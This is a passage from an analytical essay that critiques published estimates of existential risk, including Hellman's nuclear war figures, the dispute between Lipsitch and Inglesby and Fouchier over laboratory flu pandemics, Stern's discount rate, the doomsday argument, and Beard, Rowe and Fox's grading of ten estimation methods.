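| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 0.1 to 0.5 | Opinions of people involved in 1962 |
| That leads to full-scale nuclear war | 0.1 to 0.5 | The same opinions, plus the author's judgement |

The low figures give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, and the high figures give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. The second result is 25 times the first, and all of the difference comes from the two factors that are based on opinion.

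Hellman explains his choices in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for a course he taught at Stanford University in 2012. The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the 1962 crisis; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to reimpose a naval blockade on Cuba; and the American plan for missile defence in Eastern Europe.

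Rowe and Beard think Hellman's wish not to seem alarmist influenced this list, and they point out that it omits the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *99.9% Safe Maneuvers* describes both as nuclear near misses, along with the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer. Beard and colleagues say more bluntly that Hellman openly cherry-picks his evidence.

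The number of triggering events cancels out of Hellman's calculation, so leaving out events that could have led to a Cuban-style crisis but didn't doesn't change the result. Three events in 50 years, multiplied by a one in three chance of a crisis, is one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. If he had added Berlin and the Yom Kippur War as such events, he would have had five events and a one in five chance, which is still 2%. The result changes only if they count as crises as severe as Cuba. There would then be three crises in 50 years, or 6% a year, and the final range would triple to between 0.06% and 1.5%.

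The 2% is therefore based on a single crisis, which makes the "count" half of the calculation less reliable than it appears in the table. If crises occur at random with a constant yearly rate, one crisis in 50 years is compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to about 11% at 95% confidence. Hellman acknowledges in the Stanford University handout that one could argue for 1% or 4%, but his final range doesn't include this uncertainty.

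Opinions about the third step varied even more. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared he might not live to see another Saturday night. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought the chance was about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

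Hellman read these statements as supporting a range from 1% to 50%, then raised the bottom to 10% because Bundy and Dillon had not known how dangerous the situation was. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion. This is a good reason to distrust the 1%, but it also suggests that Kennedy's estimate was too low, since he did not know about the torpedoes either. Hellman left the top of the range unchanged. If he had kept Bundy's 1%, the bottom of his final range would have been 0.002% a year, a tenth of the figure he published.

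The last factor is the hardest to defend as a measurement. Kennedy had told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, so he may have meant full-scale nuclear war when he gave his odds. If he did, the third step already covers full-scale war, and the yearly risk is 0.2% to 1%. Hellman writes in the handout that he multiplied by another 10% to 50% "to avoid being seen as alarmist". This halved the top of his range and cut the bottom by a factor of ten.

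He calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a nuclear war could start, including nuclear terrorism, as *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) also reports. But omitting other causes makes an estimate too low only if the numbers for the included cause are right. A reader who agrees with Bundy could accept every other step and still think the bottom of the published range is too high.

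The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year, but an average over several decades can hide large differences. In a later book chapter, Hellman notes that the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of deterrence, although it was only 0.13% of that time. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022), written after Russia invaded Ukraine, compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years and the wartime risk to playing it once a year.

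Rowe and Beard list a 2011 article in which Hellman gave a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next century. They think he chose a cautious figure because it would be easier to organise international action around it. The study of accidental nuclear war that produced the range of 0.001% to 7% a year used Hellman's one crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate of crises between the United States and Russia, and his three events in 50 years as the maximum. The appendix describes the study's method as mathematical modelling and fault tree analysis, and a reader could easily miss that one of the inputs was Hellman's short list of events.

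### Lipsitch and Inglesby against Fouchier

The two results in the dispute over altered flu viruses lie far apart because of the inputs each side used. According to Rowe and Beard, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from two sets of records. The first contained four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. The second, from laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, contained three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 317 worker-years, which gives a rate of about 1% per worker-year.

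They relied on models to estimate the chance that an infected worker would start a worldwide outbreak. One simulation gave 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. They multiplied the infection rates by the wider range to get a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

Fouchier (2015), who does this kind of research himself, started from other people's risk analysis and lowered its probabilities to account for each precaution he thought the historical records missed. He wrote that nobody knew how much safer one set of measures made the work, but he assumed it was "at least a factor of 10". He also took flu vaccines to be about 65% effective, leaving a 35% chance that a vaccine would fail to stop the virus.

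| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per worker-year | About 1% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| What happens next | Worldwide spread | Transmission to others |
| Probability of that, after an infection | 5% to 60% | Less than 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Combined, per worker-year | 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹² |

Fouchier concluded that a laboratory infection with onward transmission would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. The 33-billion-year figure matches his probabilities if about ten people work in the laboratory.

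Per worker-year, the two results differ by a factor of between 170 million and 24 billion. Disagreement about infections accounts for a factor of 100,000, and disagreement about what happens afterwards accounts for the rest. The results also measure different outcomes, since Fouchier's is for transmission from a laboratory worker to one other person, which can happen without causing a pandemic. His figure for a pandemic should therefore be lower, so comparing pandemic figures would widen the gap.

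The choice of unit also matters because Lipsitch and Inglesby's two sets of records disagree. Comparing a year's work by ten people in Fouchier's laboratory with their figure per laboratory-year narrows the gap to a factor of about 3 million at its narrowest. An annual infection rate of 1% per worker would mean about 10% for a laboratory with ten workers, but the other records suggest 0.2% per laboratory. The historical rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of about fifty, even without any disagreement about the effect of modern safety standards.

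Fouchier is right that infections from the 1980s may be a poor guide to a modern laboratory with extra precautions. But his result requires those precautions to be extraordinarily reliable, and he assumed part of that reliability. An analyst who multiplies several reductions together also assumes that each precaution works just as well when the others have failed, but a tired worker who forgets one precaution may well forget another.

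Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments shows why even someone who is 99% sure that Fouchier was right could have good reason not to use his number. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his reasoning contains a serious mistake, and that in that case the risk is 0.05% per worker-year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The overall risk is then about 5 in a million per worker-year, more than a million times his highest figure.

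Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses as well. It is based on only seven infections, and not all the laboratories in the records were doing this kind of research. The model results for worldwide spread differ by a factor of twelve. Lipsitch and Inglesby also wrote their paper to argue for a moratorium, and Fouchier was likewise defending his own field. Even so, an error of a factor of ten in any one input would not reduce their estimate from a serious risk to a negligible one.

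The two sides put forward their figures while the US government was deciding whether to pay for such research. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the government paused new funding in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a framework for oversight. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that even a research programme of moderate size would put many lives at substantial risk. If ten laboratories worked for ten years at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, the chance of a pandemic would be roughly 1% to 10%. At Fouchier's rate, it would be at most about three in a billion. A compromise between the two figures would not be much use to a government, which first has to decide which set of assumptions to believe.

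### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's one in ten thousand

Neither side in that dispute estimated the chance that a pandemic would kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to do so in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), and Rowe and Beard describe each step of the calculation.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie started with a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic. The figures came from an analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, although Rowe and Beard note that the range does not appear explicitly in it. Gryphon had also concluded that deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the range. They then multiplied it by four to cover the whole world, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States. This gave a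 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year.

They then assumed that one in ten thousand such pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, which gave a final estimate of the annual risk between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷, or at most about 1 in 12,000 over a century.

The top of the model's range is 50 times the bottom. The one in ten thousand figure has no range. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it a conservative guess, and no data or calculation supports it. A guess of one in a hundred would make the final estimate a hundred times higher, and a guess of one in a million would make it a hundred times lower. Either change is larger than the model's whole range. Readers who see only the final range may think it reflects the uncertainty about extinction, but it reflects only the uncertainty about how often pandemics occur.

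The same paper contains two other approaches, which suggest how much the guess matters. One uses a survey of people at a conference, whose median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. That is more than 200 times the top of the modelled range over a century, although the survey question was not limited to research.

The other approach extrapolates from past attacks and wars. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used an earlier finding that deaths follow a power law. The chance that an attack kills more than x people is roughly x^(−0.5), so attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. The chance of more than five billion deaths is then about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per attack. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, which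 gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

The power law in this calculation comes from data, which makes the calculation look more empirical than the one about laboratories. But extending the power law to five billion deaths assumes that the same pattern holds for attacks far larger than any on record. The 10% is another assumption about the final step to extinction, for which there is the least evidence.

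Rowe and Beard read the figure of one in ten thousand as part of an attempt to find a realistic lower bound, to argue that people neglect biosecurity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that reducing the risk would probably cost between ten cents and tens of dollars per year of life saved, if future people's lives are valued. If the risk is higher than they assumed, biosecurity is even more cost-effective, so their argument doesn't need an accurate number.

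The argument works only if the guess is low, however. Rowe and Beard consider extinction from a pandemic extremely unlikely, because people live in so many places and there are natural limits on how deadly and contagious a disease can be. If the true figure is one in ten million, the "conservative" guess is a thousand times too high, and correcting it would raise any cost based on it a thousandfold.

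### Stern's discount rate

Rowe and Beard report that the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the costs of climate change for the British Treasury contains one of the most widely cited estimates of long-term human extinction, a 10% chance by the end of the century. Stern used the figure to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. Rowe and Beard list it under climate change, but it has nothing to do with how dangerous climate change is.

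One reason to give future benefits less weight is that there may be nobody alive to enjoy them. If this is the only reason, apart from people becoming richer, the discount rate should equal the yearly chance of extinction. A 10% chance over a century is about 0.1% a year, so a benefit 100 years away counts for about 90% of what it would today. At 1% a year it would count for only 37%, and expensive action to protect people in the distant future would look much less attractive.

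Many economists preferred a higher rate than Stern's. Rowe and Beard think he chose the highest rate he thought might be justified, so that his audience would not dismiss it as too low. They also think the astronomer Martin Rees strongly influenced him. Rees (2003) had written that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation would survive the century. This was one man's judgement, and it concerned the end of a civilisation rather than human extinction.

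A high extinction figure was a cautious choice in Stern's argument because it raised the discount rate, which weakened the case for the climate policies he was recommending. If the case still succeeded with a high figure, it would also succeed with a lower one. The figure is no longer cautious when people quote it out of context in discussions of extinction risk, where a higher figure makes the danger look worse.

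Rowe and Beard conclude that neither Stern's figure nor Hellman's deliberately low one is an attempt to state the truth. This is a fair warning, but the figures still have some value as evidence. If Rowe and Beard are right about Stern's motives, his choice of 10% suggests that he would have found a much higher risk hard to justify. His figure is therefore some evidence of the upper limit of his opinion, but weak evidence of his best guess and even weaker evidence of the actual risk.

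### Pamlin and Armstrong on unknown risks

Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report, *Global Challenges: 12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation*, gives probabilities for two levels of severity. "Infinite impact" means everyone dies, or civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers. "Infinite threshold" means a disaster that could set off a chain of events ending in such an outcome. For unknown risks over the next 100 years, the report gives a 5% chance of reaching the threshold and a 0.1% chance of infinite impact.

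Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for infinite impact from unknown risks is larger than almost all of their report's other figures for infinite impact. The figures Rowe and Beard list for nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids, supervolcanoes, synthetic biology and nanotechnology add up to about 0.035%, and the figure for unknown risks is nearly three times that total. Only Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for artificial intelligence, a range of 0% to 10%, might be higher.

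The only source listed for the unknown risks is a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In July 2008, they informally asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford for their best guesses about the chances of different types of disaster. The median answers included a 5% chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, 5% from weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 1% from nuclear wars and 0.05% from a natural pandemic. The 2% for engineered pandemics also comes from this survey.

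Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They expected many biases to have affected the answers, including the tendency to give a higher total when a question lists specific cases and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. Another reason for caution is that people who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do. Rowe and Beard add that participants at the same event may influence one another, whereas the usual argument for averaging opinions assumes that people form them independently.

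It is also unclear how these answers could produce a figure for unknown risks, because the participants were guessing about named types of disaster. Rowe and Beard record no calculation that turns the guesses into 5% or 0.1% for unnamed ones. Pamlin and Armstrong held one workshop with risk experts at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which had also published the survey, and another in London with experts from the financial sector, but the participants discussed which challenges to include in the report. Rowe and Beard say that the report lacks a transparent method for establishing its probabilities, and suggest structured elicitation for future editions.

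A rough figure may still be better than leaving unknown risks out, because omitting them amounts to assuming their probability is zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Rowe and Beard also accept that such surveys can be a first step where there is very little information. The report would be easier to use if it had presented the 0.1% as a placeholder instead of introducing it, like its other figures, as the "best current estimate" based on available assessments.

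Other entries in the appendix also draw on the survey. Pamlin and Armstrong list it among their sources for artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie used it for one of their three approaches. Including its own entry and the one for unknown risks, the survey contributes to six of the 32 entries. These six come from three publications but appear under five headings, so a reader could easily mistake them for separate pieces of evidence.

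### Stating how much confidence a number deserves

Rowe and Beard suggest that authors publish a measure of confidence next to each probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. When the IPCC calls something "likely", it means a probability of at least 66%. It adds a separate rating, such as "medium confidence", based on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. An assessor could use the same system to report high confidence in her figure for asteroids and low confidence in her figure for AI.

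For estimates like Hellman's or Millett and Snyder-Beattie's, it would be more useful to rate each factor than to rate only the final answer. Readers would then see medium confidence next to the yearly chance of a pandemic and very low confidence next to the one in ten thousand, and they could replace that figure with their own. Researchers would also see that another study of laboratory accidents would do little to improve the final answer.

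Agreement between estimates should raise the rating only if they don't share a source. Two authors who have both read Rees, for example, will tend to agree. The same caution applies to Tonn and Stiefel's panel.

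## Beard, Rowe and Fox's 2020 ratings of ten methods

After the working paper, Beard and Rowe wrote a longer review with James Fox, which they first published in December 2019. They gathered about twice as many entries as the 2018 appendix contained, sorted the methods behind them into ten types, and graded each type on four criteria. They concluded that no method is best for every purpose. They also found that people who study existential risk often repeat badly made estimates when better ones exist.

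### The sources and the grades

Beard and colleagues count 66 sources in the body of the paper, but 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard in the summary at the start of the 2024 reprint. The counts may differ because one source can contain several claims, or because of a numbering error, since the reprint's notes give the number 4 to two different works.

The 66 sources represent fewer than 66 independent pieces of work, because some works are counted more than once. The informal survey from the 2008 Oxford conference counts as five sources, one for each type of risk it covers, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper counts as two.

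The four criteria each come with three considerations:

| Criterion | Main question | Considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Does the method make good use of limited evidence? | Access to a broad range of information and expertise; a suitable way of turning it into a judgement; ease of adding new information or combining judgements |
| Uncertainty | Does it handle great uncertainty well? | Opportunities to quantify confidence; whether it tends to ignore or compound sources of uncertainty; help in overcoming bias |
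| Accessibility | Can individuals and small research groups use it? | Time; expertise; other barriers |
| Utility | Do the results help people choose policies and communicate risks? | Credibility with scientists and others; useful numbers; further insight into the risk and how to manage it |

The possible grades are very low, low, medium and high. Beard and colleagues describe the exercise as informal and do not treat the four criteria as equally important. An asterisk seems to mark a grade they were less sure of.

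| Method | Used for | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical approaches | Existential risk in general | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space, particle physics, asteroids | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Nuclear war, AI | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | None | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
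| Adapting large-scale models | Pandemics, climate, asteroids | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual subjective opinion | Existential risk in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Aggregated opinion surveys | AI, nuclear war, existential risk in general | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | None | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
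| Enhanced solicitation | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk in general | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Existential risk in general | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

The web edition of the reprint leaves three of these cells blank, including the one that should name Bayesian networks, but the printed edition fills in all three.

Beard and colleagues name Bayesian networks, adapted large-scale models and enhanced solicitation as the top scorers. All three are hard for a small group to use. They say toy models and opinion surveys do best among the more accessible methods, but by their own grades, fault trees match opinion surveys on three criteria and beat them on utility.

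### The doomsday argument

Analytical arguments estimate existential risk without evidence about any particular hazard. The most widely discussed is the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter, John Leslie and Richard Gott developed. It starts from the assumption that we probably don't live at a special point in human history.

Gott's version, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), treats each of us as a random intelligent observer. This gives a 95% chance that we live in the middle 95% of human history, with between 1/40 and 39/40 of it behind us. The future would then be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott explains in PBS's *J. Richard Gott III* that because our species is about 200,000 years old, it should last at least another 5,100 years but less than another 7.8 million.

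Under the same assumption, the chance that humanity ends within t years is t divided by the sum of t and humanity's present age. With an age of 200,000 years, the chance for the next 100 years is 100/200,100, or about 0.05%.

Other versions count people instead of years. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, estimates that about 100 billion humans have lived so far. If about 130 million are born each year, another 13 billion will be born over the next century, and the same formula gives 13/113, or about 12%. Changing only the unit from years to people makes the answer more than 200 times as high.

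In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) also counted people and estimated the risk of a global catastrophe at 0.2% a year. Beard and colleagues cite this as a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the century, although 0.2% a year compounds to about 18%. They compare it with Gott's result, a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity will not survive another 5,100 years. They attribute such differences to the version of the argument, the assumed length or size of human history, and whether the risk is constant over time. They report that few authors run the calculation under several sets of assumptions, which would show how much the assumptions matter.

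Simpson was trying to answer a well-known objection. Some philosophers hold that your existence is evidence that many people exist, a principle called the self-indication assumption. Under this principle, you are ten times as likely to exist if 2 trillion people ever live than if 200 billion do. But given that you exist, you are ten times less likely to be among the first 200 billion in the larger future. The two effects cancel, so your place in history is not evidence for either future. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists a proof that the cancellation is exact.

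Simpson's reply brings in other civilisations, which he compares to urns of numbered balls. Suppose ten urns hold 20 balls between them, numbered from 1 within each urn, and you draw a ball with the number 3. If five urns hold three balls each and five hold one, five balls have that number. If one urn holds eleven balls and the other nine hold one each, only one ball does. Your draw therefore favours the first arrangement by five to one. Both arrangements contain 20 balls, so a preference for larger total populations makes no difference. Simpson argues that our place in human history likewise favours a universe of many small civilisations over one with a few enormous ones.

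A reader can accept this only if she regards herself as a random draw from all observers in the universe. Simpson argues that someone who forgot where she was born should bet on a populous country, and that if humans had colonised other planets, she should bet on a populous planet. He thinks it shouldn't matter whether those planets' inhabitants came from Earth or evolved separately. This last step is the hardest to accept, because we know that other countries exist but not whether other civilisations do.

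Lampton rejects the argument entirely. He thinks it misuses statistical inference and mistakenly treats one's place in a ranked list of people as a random draw. He concludes that it has no predictive power.

Even a sympathetic reader should give the result little weight when other evidence is available. For example, Gott's rule gives an 80-year-old woman an even chance of living another 80 years, because it uses only her age. Gott points out that his range for humanity fits the average lifespan of a mammal species, about two million years, but the top of the range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so it would probably include that average anyway.

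Beard and colleagues mention two other analytical arguments. The simulation argument connects the chance of imminent extinction with the chance that we live in a computer simulation. The Great Filter argument connects it with the chance that there is intelligent life on other planets. If life often begins but civilisations rarely spread through space, something must usually stop life from getting that far, and it may still lie ahead of us. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate of this risk, but Beard and colleagues report that the paper was never published and is not available online.

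All these arguments take few resources to use, which explains their one high grade. Beard and colleagues still think they can help in choosing a prior, and say Leslie used the doomsday argument this way. But if two versions of that argument give 0.05% and 12%, it doesn't settle which prior to choose either.

### Extrapolation and toy models

Extrapolation turns a count of past events into a yearly probability. Researchers have used it for hazards such as asteroid impacts, large eruptions and solar storms.

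Averages can suggest a regularity that isn't there. Rowe and Beard borrow an example from the risk analyst Gordon Woo. Six earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, on average about 22 years apart, so seismologists predicted another for 1988. It didn't come until 2004.

If no large enough event has ever happened, an analyst can assume that event sizes follow a mathematical curve, fit the curve to smaller events, and use it to estimate the chance of a very large one. The choice of curve can matter more than the data. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power law for deaths from biological attacks, as Pete Riley did for solar storms. Ghalid Bagus used an exponential curve for deaths from influenza pandemics. Suppose one event in ten kills more than a million people. Under a power law in which events ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, one in a hundred kills more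 than ten million. Under an exponential curve through the same point, only one in ten billion does. An analyst with only a short record of smaller events may not be able to tell which curve is right.

Solar storms illustrate the problem. Jeffrey Love compared his and Riley's estimates of the probability of a storm like the Carrington event, a severe geomagnetic storm in 1859. He concluded only that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

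A toy model can also multiply the probabilities of several events in a chain, as Hellman did for nuclear war and both sides did in the dispute over laboratory escapes. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the low ends of the ranges together, and the high ends together, exaggerates the uncertainty, because several extreme values are unlikely to occur at once. If three independent factors each have a 90% range whose top is 100 times its bottom, this method gives a range whose top is a million times its bottom. The correct 90% range spans a factor of about 3,000 if the uncertainty in each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

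But a calculated range can also be much too narrow, because it ignores the possibility that the future will differ from the past. Fouchier raised this objection to the use of old laboratory records. David Manheim, who studied estimates of natural pandemic risk, argued that travel, crowded cities and factory farms might make the danger higher than history implies.

Beard and colleagues gave these methods low grades for everything except accessibility. They acknowledge that statistical techniques for measuring uncertainty exist, but think analysts underuse them. They also worry that people find the results most useful when the analyst is overconfident. Surprisingly, they grade these methods slightly lower for rigour than an individual's opinion. The same grade covers both nuclear war and asteroids. It makes more sense for nuclear war, where the record is short and disputed, than for asteroids,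 where a count of past impacts is surely better than an unexplained opinion.

### The anthropic shadow and near misses

The anthropic shadow also distorts the historical record, since catastrophes that leave no observers can't appear in it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, half of which suffer a huge asteroid impact. Suppose nine out of ten such impacts stop intelligent life from evolving, and that it evolves on all the other planets. Observers then appear on the 500 planets without an impact and on 50 of those with one. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, have an impact in their record, although 50% of all the planets suffered one.

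The bias depends on how deadly the event is. If only one impact in ten prevented observers, 450 of 950 inhabited planets (47%) would have an impact in their record, which is close to the true figure. The shadow therefore seriously distorts estimates of the risk of total extinction, but has little effect on estimates for disasters that nearly always leave survivors.

Beard and colleagues say that most researchers ignore the effect. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for it in their work on particle colliders. They reasoned that if natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before a catastrophe could destroy them. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that the chance of such a catastrophe must be less than one in a billion per year. They combined this with an earlier analysis by Robert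 Jaffe and colleagues to get their bound of one in a trillion per year.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes both steps. It argues that the date of Earth's formation is not, in general, enough to infer the risk of planetary catastrophe. Tegmark and Bostrom took Jaffe's analysis to show that colliders are at least 1,000 times less dangerous than nature, but the paper argues that the analysis supports a factor of only 10. With that factor, even someone who accepts the first step gets a bound of one in ten billion per year, a hundred times higher than Tegmark and Bostrom's. Correcting for the anthropic shadow therefore introduces assumptions that are open to dispute.

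Near misses are most useful for filling gaps in the record when an analyst knows the ratio of misses to hits. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle that reaches its orbit has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. If astronomers saw 36 asteroids of a given size pass inside that circle in a century, they could estimate roughly one impact every 10,000 years, even if none had ever hit. Earth's gravity would make impacts somewhat more frequent.

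No such ratio exists for nuclear crises. Nobody knows whether one false alarm in ten or one in ten thousand would have led to war, so a longer list of alarms can't be turned into a probability without somebody's judgement. Woo recommends using near misses in many fields, but they clearly provide much better evidence in some than in others.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers developed fault trees to study how systems fail. An analyst puts the failure at the top and works down through its possible causes. Two causes meet at an "and" gate if both are necessary, and at an "or" gate if either is enough. If the causes are independent, she multiplies their probabilities at an "and" gate. At an "or" gate, she can add the probabilities if they are small, because the causes will rarely happen together.

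Suppose a country launches nuclear missiles by mistake only if there is a serious false alarm and its leaders believe it. A sensor fault causes such an alarm in 2% of years and an operator's error in 3%, so the "or" gate gives a yearly chance of a serious false alarm of about 5%. If leaders have a 1% chance of believing a false alarm, the "and" gate gives a yearly risk of mistaken launch of about 0.05%.

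But an international crisis could make operators more nervous and leaders more credulous. Suppose a crisis occurs in one year in ten. In those years the chance of an alarm is 23%, and the chance that leaders would believe it is 8.2%. In other years the figures are 3% and 0.2%. The averages are still 5% and 1%, but the true yearly risk is 0.19%, almost four times the fault tree's estimate. A Bayesian network can include the crisis as a variable that influences both the alarm and the leaders' belief, which explains most of its advantage in the grades. Beard and colleagues cite a proof that analysts can convert any fault tree into a Bayesian network, so switching to a network needn't lose anything except simplicity.

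Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and a colleague used a fault tree to model accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. A later model by Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett covers more countries and scenarios but gives no overall probability. Rowe and Beard also describe a tree by Barrett and Baum in which an AI catastrophe requires six conditions. Two people who agree on the tree's structure could still reach very different results. The probability of catastrophe is 1.6% if each condition has a 50% chance given the ones before it, and 53% if each has a 90% chance.

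The diagram is still useful because it shows where a precaution would break the chain. Beard and colleagues gave both methods a medium grade for utility for this reason, but they were unsure about the grade. A model that leaves out an important cause may give policymakers false confidence. Rowe and Beard add that every cause has further causes, so someone has to decide where the tree should stop.

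The high grades for Bayesian networks warrant some caution because nobody had yet used one to estimate an existential risk. The grades reflect what the method could do if used well, whereas most other methods also have a record of careless use that counts against them.

### Adapted climate, epidemic and asteroid models

Adapting large models that specialists had built for other purposes got the best grades on the criteria other than accessibility. Nita Madhav used an influenza model to study how a pandemic like the one in 1918 would unfold today. Astronomers use models of asteroid orbits to estimate the chance of an impact.

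Climate researchers have adapted the IPCC's work in several ways to estimate the chance of extreme warming. Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan changed how the IPCC's modelling treated emissions, and found a 5% chance of more than 5°C of warming within eight decades. Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman used the IPCC's published uncertainty to estimate at least a 3% chance of eventual warming of 6°C with low to medium emissions, and about 10% with medium to high emissions. Ian Dunlop and David Spratt argued that the IPCC had omitted slow processes such as thawing permafrost. After correcting for this, they gave a 50% chance of more than 4°C.

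Most of these models were not designed for catastrophes, so catastrophic outcomes are at the limit of what they can represent. A 6°C result might indicate a real danger or a failure of the model. Beard and colleagues trust adaptations by people who understand the model well but distrust quick corrections to its output. They recommend that only the better-resourced groups in existential risk research try this approach.

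The grades also cover only part of the process of estimating an existential risk. A climate model gives a temperature, but someone still has to estimate the chance that such warming would end civilisation. John Halstead, for example, assumed that climate change would become an existential risk above 10°C and estimated a roughly 3.5% chance of that much warming. He chose the threshold by his own judgement, and Beard and colleagues count his paper as individual opinion despite the evidence he presents.

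### The 45% figure and what it means

Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the 66 sources relied "at least in part" on subjective opinions that the sources did not tie directly to any specific model, data or analytical argument. These included every source on AI.

The 45% figure amounts to about 30 sources, which is enough to show that unsupported judgement plays a large part in this literature. It doesn't show that most estimates rest on judgement, or that all of the 45% are pure guesses. The sources on AI include a fault tree by Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, so the group must contain at least one model that takes some of its inputs from opinion.

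The other 55% also involve some judgement. An author who refers to data has to decide which events to count, and one who refers to a model has to decide whether it fits. A different rule for classifying sources could easily raise or lower the figure.

The percentage also describes the sources the reviewers found, which are not a random sample of estimates. Repeated entries affect it too. If all five entries for the Oxford survey are in the group, they make up about a sixth of it. Counting the survey once would change the share to about 26 out of 62, or 42%, which is a small difference but enough to show that the second digit of the percentage means little.

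The count doesn't measure the quality of the opinions. Scientists in many fields use expert judgement successfully when they lack data, but Beard and colleagues cite Granger Morgan's warning that there may be no reliable expertise on highly ambiguous phenomena. This could be true of some existential risks, in which case asking more people would not help.

### Individual opinions and surveys

Some authors simply state a probability, as Rees and Stern did. Others, such as Clark Chapman on asteroids, review a lot of evidence first but have no specific method for turning it into a number. Beard, Rowe and Fox gave individual opinion a very low grade for uncertainty because authors rarely report a range and people tend to be overconfident, especially when their names are attached to a figure. Beard and colleagues think more careful procedures, such as those Tonn and Stiefel described, would add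 little work.

Beard and colleagues gave estimates from famous scientists a low grade for utility because other scientists find them less credible and because they explain little about how to reduce the risk. Journalists and policymakers, however, often like these estimates.

Surveys combine many opinions, usually by taking the median. The theoretical case for combining opinions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. The argument works only if people know something about the question and don't share the same errors. No one can check whether people know enough about extinction, and those who attend the same conferences and read the same books probably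 share errors.

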